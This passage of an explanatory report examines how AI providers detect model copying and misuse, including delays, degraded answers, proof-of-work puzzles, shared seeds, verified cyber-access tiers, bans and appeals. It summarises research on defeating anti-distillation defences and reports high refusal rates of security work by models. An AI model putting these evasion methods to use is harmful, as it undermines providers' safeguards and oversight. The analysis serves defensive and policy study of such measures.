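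For model copying, a tenth is probably too low. The companies that Anthropic accused in February used about 24,000 accounts, so missing one account would have added only a tiny part of the total harm to Anthropic, while a wrongful ban harms a customer just as much however large the campaign is. Providers also have a reason to underestimate the harm from false positives, since customers bear most of it.

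The rule assumes that the response stops the attack, but a delay rarely does. If a delay prevents only 1% of the harm, the provider should weigh its drawbacks against that 1%, and the ratio needed rises from 0.2 to 20. Slowing everybody therefore makes sense only if it hinders attackers.

A provider can reach a high ratio by combining evidence. Two independent flags with a ratio of 90 each combine to give a ratio of 8,100, which makes the odds about four to one that the account is attacking. But if both detectors reacted to the same unusual topic, the second flag adds little evidence.

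### Delays, checks and human review

Providers' published rules already follow a rough scale from mild to severe responses. Google's *usage policies* for the Gemini API list an email asking what the customer is doing, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort for serious violations, permanent account closure.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a delay as the "lower-consequence" first step against a user who may be breaking its policies. Answers normally appear word by word as the model writes them, but OpenAI may hold back a suspected user's answer while it runs more checks, then either start sending it or stop the request. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier completely, and it says it can't currently unblock individual identifiers. A false positive does much more harm when the block can't be reversed, so such a block needs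 correspondingly stronger evidence.

These rules mainly concern harmful use, not copying, but they affect legitimate users in similar ways. Delays add up when a program makes many calls in a row. A two-second check on each call would delay a chatbot user by two seconds per reply, but it would add almost three minutes to the average coding-agent session described earlier, which had 84 model calls.

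A provider can also reduce the harm from a mistake by acting against fewer people. Many businesses send their own users' queries through one account, so suspending the account for one user's behaviour can cut off all the others. OpenAI encourages businesses to attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. If it then suspects a user of a cyberattack, it may temporarily cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data it doesn't retain, OpenAI also checks requests individually and may return an error for one that looks suspicious, even partway through an answer.

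Human review before a suspension protects customers only if reviewers can tell them from attackers. Suppose reviewers correctly identify 80% of the attackers sent to them but mistake 10% of the innocent customers for attackers. Of the 1,045 accounts the example detector flags, they would confirm 136 as attackers, but 100 of those would belong to innocent customers. Review would spare the other 900 innocent customers. At ten minutes per account, each round of flags would take about 174 hours to review. Customers also lose some privacy, because staff may read their queries. Google says only authorised employees can do this, and only to enforce its policies.

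Mild measures can still anger customers if a provider applies them widely. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that paying users complained after OpenAI moved their emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. OpenAI did this for safety, not to stop attacks, but customers it moved by mistake lost the model they had chosen.

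### Giving suspects worse answers

US security agencies have advised providers to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Tests suggest that most simple alterations hurt customers at least as much as they hurt distillers.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a small language model on 10,000 answers from a larger one and repeated this with nine alterations to the answers. Jiang measured how well the small model did and how good the altered answers were for an ordinary user. The table shows the results on 500 competition mathematics problems. The users' column is calculated from the reported percentage losses.

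| Change to the answers | Correct answers that users receive | Correct answers from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 68.2% | 64.4% |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing answers or giving wrong ones reduced accuracy far more for users than for the copier. Paraphrasing also lowered the share of working programs from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%, while the copy's programming score hardly changed. Cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens harmed users least but gave almost no protection.

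Removing the reasoning was the only change that hindered the copy much, and it did so only in mathematics. However, the fall to 12.6% for users is odd, because Jiang describes software that deletes the working from an answer the model has already written, which should leave a correct result correct. If the software also damaged many of the results, both figures in the last row exaggerate the effect of hiding the reasoning. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and only a copier who did nothing to clean up the data.

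A more targeted method changes how the model chooses its words. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, start with a small stand-in for the copier's model, and make a second version of it that is slightly worse at a skill such as mathematics. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token from a list of probabilities. The method gives each possible token the score

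score = log p(token) / τ + λ × [log p_worse(token) − log p_stand-in(token)] / ε

Here p is the probability the provider's model gives the token, and the part in brackets is positive if the worse version gives the token a higher probability than the normal stand-in does. The constant τ sets how random the choice is, ε is how far the worse version differs from the stand-in, and λ is the strength of the defence. This makes the model more likely to choose tokens that should push a copy towards the worse version but are still plausible according to p.

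At one setting, the provider's model still solved 70% of a set of problems, while training on its answers made the copy worse than before. Making the answers more random achieved this only when the provider's model fell to 20%. The defence still reduces the provider's accuracy, by about 20% for a 40% drop in the copy's, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). A wrongly flagged customer would receive these less accurate answers.

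The altered text can also be hard to read. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical reasoning, nonsense words and loops of repeated text. A customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer sees this damage, but copiers can remove some of it. Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training, which needed no extra queries, and the copy did significantly better than in the original evaluation.

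Researchers are still trying to weaken copies of a model without weakening the model itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) calls earlier methods impractical because they also weaken the provider's model, and reports that rewriting the model's reasoning reduced a copy's accuracy by up to 61.3%. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) has the same aim.

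### Making suspects solve puzzles

An older proposal leaves the answers alone and makes suspicious customers spend computing time. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), every customer has to solve a puzzle before reading an answer. The puzzles become harder for customers whose queries reveal an unusual amount about the model. It works as follows:

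1. The provider trains 50 or 250 extra models on separate parts of its data. When an image arrives, each of them votes on its label.
2. The provider calculates how much the answer reveals, called its privacy cost. A close vote costs more than a unanimous one.
3. It adds this to the account's total and finds the difference, x, from the total expected of a legitimate customer after the same number of queries.
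4. It sets the puzzle's expected time in proportion to a^x, with a = 1.0075 in the tests, so the time doubles with every 93 units of difference.
5. The customer's computer looks for a string of characters which, added to a given text, produces a hash that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the provider can check the solution with one.

To judge how close a vote is, the provider imagines adding random noise to the vote counts and estimates the chance that the winner would change:

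chance = ½ × sum over the other labels i of erfc((n_top − n_i) / 2σ)

Here n_top is the number of votes for the winning label, n_i the number for label i, and σ the size of the noise. The function erfc is 1 when the two counts are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. With 250 models and σ = 10, as in two of the tests, the chance is practically zero for a unanimous vote and 24% for a vote of 130 to 120.

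Dziedzic and colleagues measured how much the puzzles increased the time it took to get all the answers. They ran between 8,000 and 24,000 queries for each type of user, except for the attack with invented images, which needed millions. The table shows the time with puzzles as a multiple of the time without them.

| Who sends the queries | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
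|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Copier with the same kind of images | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Copier who alters a few real images | 1.24 | 7.7 | 1.35 |
| Copier with images of other things | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Copier with invented images | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

Legitimate users waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the researchers' limit of twice the original time. Some copiers waited more than 100 times as long. But copiers with the right kind of images waited no longer than legitimate users, and they made the most accurate copies on all three collections.

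The puzzles delayed legitimate users only slightly in the test, where those users all sent random images of the kind the model had learned from. A customer with unusual images would probably get puzzles as hard as those given to a copier who sends images of other things. For 10,000 queries to the digit model, that would raise the waiting time from 74 seconds to almost six hours. A customer whose queries reveal less than expected also gets harder puzzles, because the method ignores the direction of the difference. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest allowing a range of normal values if legitimate customers vary, but they didn't test this.

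The waits would also be unpredictable, because the customer's computer has to find the solution by trial and error. A puzzle that takes ten seconds on average takes more than 30 seconds about one time in 20. Customers with slow computers wait longer, while a well-funded copier can rent faster ones. A copier could also spread the work over many accounts to keep each account's total low. The researchers proposed preventing this by setting the difficulty separately for each query, but left that for later work.

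No one appears to have published a test of the method on a language model. The votes work because an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text, so the method would need a new way to measure what an answer reveals. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) found a similar obstacle for encoders, which don't return labels. It concluded that requiring a small puzzle for every query could stop people from flooding the service, but that the right difficulty would be hard to set.

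### Defences that treat every account alike

A provider can avoid deciding which accounts are suspicious by changing the service for everybody. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities. This avoids false accusations, but every customer loses information. Developers can no longer read the full reasoning to find an error or use the probabilities to judge how sure the model is.

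*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that should be invisible to anyone with only one account. A language model's answers vary because the software uses random numbers to choose each token. These numbers come from a seed, and the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. Normally each query gets its own random seed. Under the new method, the provider sorts queries into topics and derives each seed from the topic and the number of queries the account has already sent on it.

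If a copier sends the same algebra question from 50 accounts, and it is each account's first question on that topic, all 50 queries get the same seed and the copier receives the same answer 50 times. A customer with a single account gets a new seed for every query, and each possible answer is as likely as before. The model is unchanged, so the answers are no less accurate.

For a simplified version without topics, Diao and colleagues prove that shared seeds loosen the bound on the gap between a copy's performance in training and on new data. With K accounts that each send T queries, the bound usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(K × T). With shared seeds, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because the other accounts add nothing. For 50 accounts, sharing seeds makes the bound about seven times as large.

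With topics, the bound uses N, the number of topics that the copier's queries cover, in place of K, and it has further error terms. It therefore shows a benefit only if the copier has many more accounts than topics. The tests on language models had 7,500 or more topics and only ten versions of each question, so the evidence that the defence works on language models comes from the test measurements rather than the bound.

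| Skill and copier's model | Before copying | Normal answers | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

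The copies kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so the defence slows copying but doesn't prevent it. In these tests, versions of the same question shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate sorting mistakes. A test with images suggests that the sharing has to be nearly complete to have much effect. The standard measure of image error rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with complete sharing and correct sorting, but only to 9.2 when 70% of the random variation was shared and 70% of the queries were sorted correctly.

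A copier might avoid the defence by sending all queries on one topic from the same account. Diao and colleagues think this would be difficult because the provider keeps the list of topics secret, but they don't claim that secrecy guarantees protection. Sorting queries roughly by subject might recover some of the loss.

Shared seeds disadvantage legitimate groups that send similar queries from many accounts, such as academics evaluating a model on a large scale. These groups would see less variety than the model really produces and might draw wrong conclusions about how consistent it is. Diao and colleagues recommend giving them access without shared seeds, so the provider still has to decide who qualifies.

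"Lossless" also describes only what one account sees. If two companies each ask for a coffee shop name for the first time, they could get the same one. Two students who enter the same essay question could hand in the same essay. Independent seeds would make such coincidences much rarer.

### Testing whether the work moves

A provider can also use a mild response to gather more evidence. If one program controls many accounts and the provider slows some of them, the program may send their work through the others. Khilar simulated a test for this on the WildChat log:

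1. A detector picks out a group of suspicious accounts. The provider chooses 50 other accounts that behave most like them, and watches those.
2. In each of 12 weeks, the provider decides at random whether to slow the suspicious group.
3. It measures whether the watched accounts send more queries on the suspected subject in the weeks when it slows the group, or in the week after.
4. It compares the increase with what the other 4,093 possible schedules would have given for the same traffic. If fewer than 1% give an increase at least as large, the test counts as positive.

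The provider's random choice makes the comparison fair because homework deadlines and news, which may change the traffic, don't depend on its schedule. In 120 runs in which no work moved, the test was positive once, close to the intended false positive rate of 1%. When the detector had found about half of a campaign's accounts and the campaign moved its work to the rest, the test was positive in every run. A campaign that didn't move its work lost 40% of its output.

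Legitimate companies also move work between accounts when one slows down, a practice called failover. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts with automatic failover, half of them in the suspicious group. The test was positive in 82% to 98% of runs. For such a team, a positive result has an evidence ratio of only 1.0 to 1.2, so it is almost no evidence that the accounts are attacking.

The test is therefore more useful when fewer of the wrongly flagged groups use failover. If none do, the evidence ratio is about 100. If 10% do, and the test is positive for 90% of those, the ratio falls to about 10. If half do, it is about 2. Khilar notes that only providers can measure this share.

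Khilar estimates that the provider would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detects, based on how accurately the detector picked out accounts in populations of 5,000 to 7,552. On average, each of these accounts would be slow for six of the 12 weeks, and a copier could collect data throughout.

Khilar also tried a test that doesn't slow down any user. Each answer ended with one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random. If an account later asked a question that the provider had suggested only to another account, the two were probably sharing answers. Within four weeks, the test detected 62% of campaigns that took 10% of their later queries from the suggestions, but it never detected campaigns that used a fixed set of prompts. A legitimate team whose members shared answers triggered the test exactly as often as a campaign did.

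## Do verified access, explanations and appeals protect legitimate users?

Verified access, explanations and appeals protect some users, mostly security professionals who can document who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic relax their rules on hacking for customers who pass an identity check, but these programmes don't relax the detectors for model copying. Customers wrongly flagged for copying have to appeal, usually without knowing the evidence against them.

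### How verified access works

Under verified access, customers prove their identity or purpose in advance, and the provider then applies looser rules to their accounts. This can prevent many false flags when a few customers receive a large share of them. In the earlier example, the 2% of legitimate accounts that do unusual work receive about half of the service's roughly 990 false flags a week. If all of these customers passed verification, and looser rules cut their weekly chance of a flag from 25% to 1%, the total would fall to about 510. If only half of them applied, it would fall to about 750.

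Verification should also make attackers rarer among the accounts that pass, but only if verified accounts are hard for attackers to get. If one verified account in 20,000 is attacking, instead of one in 2,000, the provider needs evidence ten times as strong to justify the same response.

### Programmes for security work

People looking for a software flaw to fix send much the same queries as people looking for one to exploit. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

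Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer access tiers with looser restrictions. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID, business registration for organisations |
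| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on computer systems, exploit development | Also proof of security work, such as accreditation or certified testers |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Defensive work | Identity check, plus a physical security key for individuals |
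| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's programme page gives no comparable figure. Outsiders cannot calculate how often verification itself makes mistakes without knowing how many legitimate applicants each company turned down.

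Only OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures on fewer refusals. The company sent its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws, and counted how many requests the models completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
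| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue appears to achieve almost nothing in this test, which leaves out the everyday work Blue is meant for. OpenAI blocks requests with separate screening software and by training the model to refuse some. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the screening but left the model's own refusals, which stop most requests for advanced attacks. The test therefore doesn't show how often Blue spares a malware analyst from a mistaken block. A completion rate of 95% doesn't measure accuracy either, because the model would complete as many requests for a thief using an approved account.

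Individuals also get less from Blue on newer models. They can't apply for Red, and OpenAI's most recent general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Both companies warn that approved users will still have some legitimate work blocked.

Anthropic says its programme adjusts only its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI keeps its other safeguards in force for Daybreak users. Neither programme would therefore help a company that benchmarks a model before buying it, although Khilar's original detector flagged such benchmark runs as often as it flagged distillation.

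### What verification costs the customer

The most obvious drawback of identity verification is the loss of privacy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the outside company Persona collects a photo of the customer's identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Persona records facial geometry, which counts as biometric data.

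Customers in Anthropic's security programme usually also have to let the company retain their queries so it can monitor for misuse. A security team's queries may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data in storage they control.

In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. By early December, its target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer. A company that applies during a break-in may not get the higher tier until the break-in is over, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it in the meantime.

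Some legitimate users can't qualify for verified access. Anthropic accepts only original, physical government documents with a photo, so it rejects phone-based driving licences and temporary paper IDs. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan as well as the security key. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for a year and has at least two certified testers. Anthropic wrote in an October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

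Attackers can steal or rent an identity that qualifies. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse. A physical key stops a thief who has only a password, but it doesn't stop a verified person from lending out the key and the account. Identity checks probably hinder large campaigns more than small ones, because a reseller that needs 20,000 verified accounts has to find thousands of people willing to show their faces, while an attacker who needs five accounts can ask friends.

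Verification also creates new ways for honest customers to lose access. If an organisation exceeds the user limit of one of the upper tiers in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the looser rules until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts as a user towards that limit.

OpenAI made a larger mistake, which it acknowledges, in August 2026. When it corrected a fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, users wrote that they lost access without notice around 19 August. OpenAI emailed those affected and asked them to verify again, but several reported that they failed the new check and that the page locked them out after three attempts. One user, who had used the service for more than a month, wrote that support staff confirmed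 the technical fault but couldn't restore the earlier approval.

The faulty process may have wrongly admitted some of these people, in which case the later refusals were correct. The users had no way to find out whether this had happened to them, because OpenAI's support staff can't give details of the checks behind a failed verification. Support staff can't override the failure either.

### The bans after Russian passport checks

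In October 2026, Claude users reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who was banned two days after paying for a subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared, so the cause remains unclear.

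Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but it does in New Zealand, and its published policy restricts regions, not nationalities. The reports could have several explanations:

- Correct enforcement of the regional rule: the user really was in Russia and was hiding it with a VPN. Another edition of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. Such a ban is deliberate, however harmless the user, so it is not a false positive.
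- Mistaken enforcement of the regional rule: Anthropic's systems took the passport as a sign that the user was in Russia. This would be a false positive for the regional rule, but it would not mean that Anthropic had mistaken the user for an attacker.
- An unpublished rule on nationality: the ban would be deliberate, and proof of living in New Zealand would not reverse it. The failure would be that customers could not have known the rule before they paid.
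- Another violation: the account had already raised suspicion, which might also be why Anthropic asked for identification.

Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either. That is evidence against a general ban on citizens of unsupported countries, but Anthropic could still have a rule that covers only Russians. In the ban letter, Anthropic told the user in Georgia that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that its team had confirmed them, but didn't say which part of the policy the user had broken. A user who doesn't know whether the problem is location, nationality or conduct can't tell whether to send a residence permit, a description of the work, or nothing.

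Whatever the cause, such reports give honest customers with unusual papers a reason to avoid verification, even where it would protect them.

### Researchers who test models

Researchers who test safeguards are especially likely to be flagged because they have to do what detectors look for, such as trying to fool a filter, often with many variations of one query. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the leading companies' terms forbid independent tests of most sensitive flaws, and that companies have suspended researchers without warning, a reason or a chance to appeal.

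The proposal's evidence for the suspensions is an article by Marcus and Southen, and Southen also co-wrote the proposal. Its account of the wider effects comes from informal discussions among researchers who evaluate AI systems. This evidence shows that researchers fear suspension and are sometimes suspended, but not how often. The reported effects are still plausible. Some researchers wait for others to go first, test text when images might reveal more serious problems, or share findings only with close contacts. A suspension also stops a researcher's other work on the same model.

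Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if it follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To deal with attackers who call themselves researchers, companies could either let universities or nonprofit organisations decide who gets a protected account or give suspended researchers a transparent way to contest the suspension.

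Verified access can leave out independent researchers, because universities can vouch more easily for their own staff. Anyone can appeal, but an independent researcher may miss a publication deadline while waiting for the result.

Providers have since opened more routes for researchers. Anthropic lets independent researchers and people who hunt for software flaws apply for Defense Access. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invited experienced testers to apply to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, in this case about weapons of mass destruction. These routes permit selected kinds of test, and the company still chooses who takes part. That was Longpre and colleagues' main objection to the researcher programmes of 2024, since good connections seemed to improve an applicant's chances. Anthropic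 also reserves the right to withdraw its security access at its sole discretion if it sees a policy violation. A researcher who studies model copying would need protection from a different set of detectors.

### What happens after a ban

For banned users, Anthropic publishes an appeal procedure with these steps:

1. The user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. The form isn't available to anyone who can't log in.
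2. The Safeguards team, which enforces Anthropic's policies, can investigate why the company disabled the account.
3. Anthropic replies by email. It gives no deadline, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.
4. Meanwhile the user can export data or delete the account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

The export helps somebody who would otherwise lose months of conversations. It does little for a business whose product stopped working when it lost API access, because the business needs the service back and may already have the data in its own systems. The lack of a deadline for deciding appeals matters most to such a customer. Anthropic may count a ban it overturns after six weeks as a success in its figures, even if the customer's own users have left by then.

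Anthropic also warns users about suspected violations, and anyone who thinks a warning is mistaken can contest it by email. It bases warnings to API customers on how much violating behaviour it finds across the whole account, so a company may receive one because of what its users typed. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing learn of the pause when they log in and can request a review.

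After wrongly banning a developer in November, Google let more users lift a suspension themselves with a text message, without a reviewer. Google already had a practice of warning people who misused one of its AI services, then blocking them from that service only. According to Sharma, Google called this the standard approach.

Verification by text message takes seconds, but it shows only that the person has the phone linked to the account. That is enough to resolve a suspected hijacking but not a suspicion of model copying, because a copier can also receive a text message. To judge a suspicion of copying, somebody has to read the customer's explanation of what the answers are used for. Google's change therefore helps most with the kind of false positive the developer experienced, while Anthropic's form can in principle deal with either kind.

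Users who regain their accounts may also have lost data. Google says it doesn't delete data immediately when it suspends an account, but according to TechSpot, some users replied that files and emails were missing when they got their accounts back.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to receive reasons and to complain, but its duties depend on the type of service, and most model APIs probably fall outside its strongest rules.

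A hosting service stores information at its users' request. If it removes content or closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the service relied on, the law or term in question, any use of automated tools, and the ways to contest the decision.

An online platform is a hosting service that spreads its users' content to the public, such as a social network. Unless it is a small company, it must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and it can't use software alone to decide them. Users can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts.

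A model API normally sends each answer only to the customer who asked, so it is unlikely to be an online platform under the DSA. It is less clear whether it is a hosting service. Storing a file that a customer uploads for later use looks like hosting, but the logs a provider keeps to detect abuse are not stored at the customer's request. A provider might also argue that it banned a suspected copier for a pattern of behaviour, not for the content of any query. Even for its chat service, Anthropic treats only some aspects as covered by the DSA. An API customer would be unwise to count on the DSA for a detailed explanation.

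### Which reasons can a provider safely give?

Providers can argue for saying little because detailed explanations show attackers what to avoid, but this argument applies to some explanations much more than to others. If a provider tells a copier that its prompts share a template, the copier will vary the template. The US security agencies used similar reasoning when they advised providers not to tell suspected distillers about altered answers.

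| What the provider discloses | Use to a wrongly flagged customer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| How to appeal, by when, and whether a person made the decision | Can plan for the interruption | None |
| The rule, such as regional restriction or copying | Knows which evidence to send | Little, since the rules are public |
| The dates and the key or user concerned | Can find the program or employee responsible | Some, if only part of a campaign was noticed |
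| Examples of flagged queries | Can explain the project behind them | Considerable: shows which queries to disguise |
| Linked accounts | Can point out a mistaken link | Considerable: shows which accounts remain undetected |
| The signals and the threshold | Seldom needed to explain legitimate work | Most: shows how far to change behaviour |

Providers could safely give the information in the first two rows to nearly everyone. In the passport cases, a user in New Zealand who was told about the regional rule would have known to send proof of residence, while an attacker would have learned nothing beyond what Anthropic's list of supported countries already shows. OpenAI already gives such reasons for some security blocks. Its API can return an error named for its cyber policy, and users may see a message saying that OpenAI has sent their request to a different model to reduce the risk of abuse.

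Secrecy about the reasons for bans also hurts honest customers more than it hurts large attackers. An attacker with thousands of accounts can compare the banned accounts with the surviving ones and work out part of the reason, but a company with only one account can't. Secrecy still slows the attacker down, especially if the provider bans accounts in batches, which makes the cause of each ban harder to infer.

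Some appeals will depend on evidence that a provider can't safely show the customer, such as a supposed link to other accounts. An outside reviewer could examine that evidence in confidence and hear the customer's explanation. Longpre and colleagues want universities or nonprofit organisations to play a similar role by vouching for researchers. The customer still wouldn't see the evidence, but someone other than the provider would check the detector's decision.
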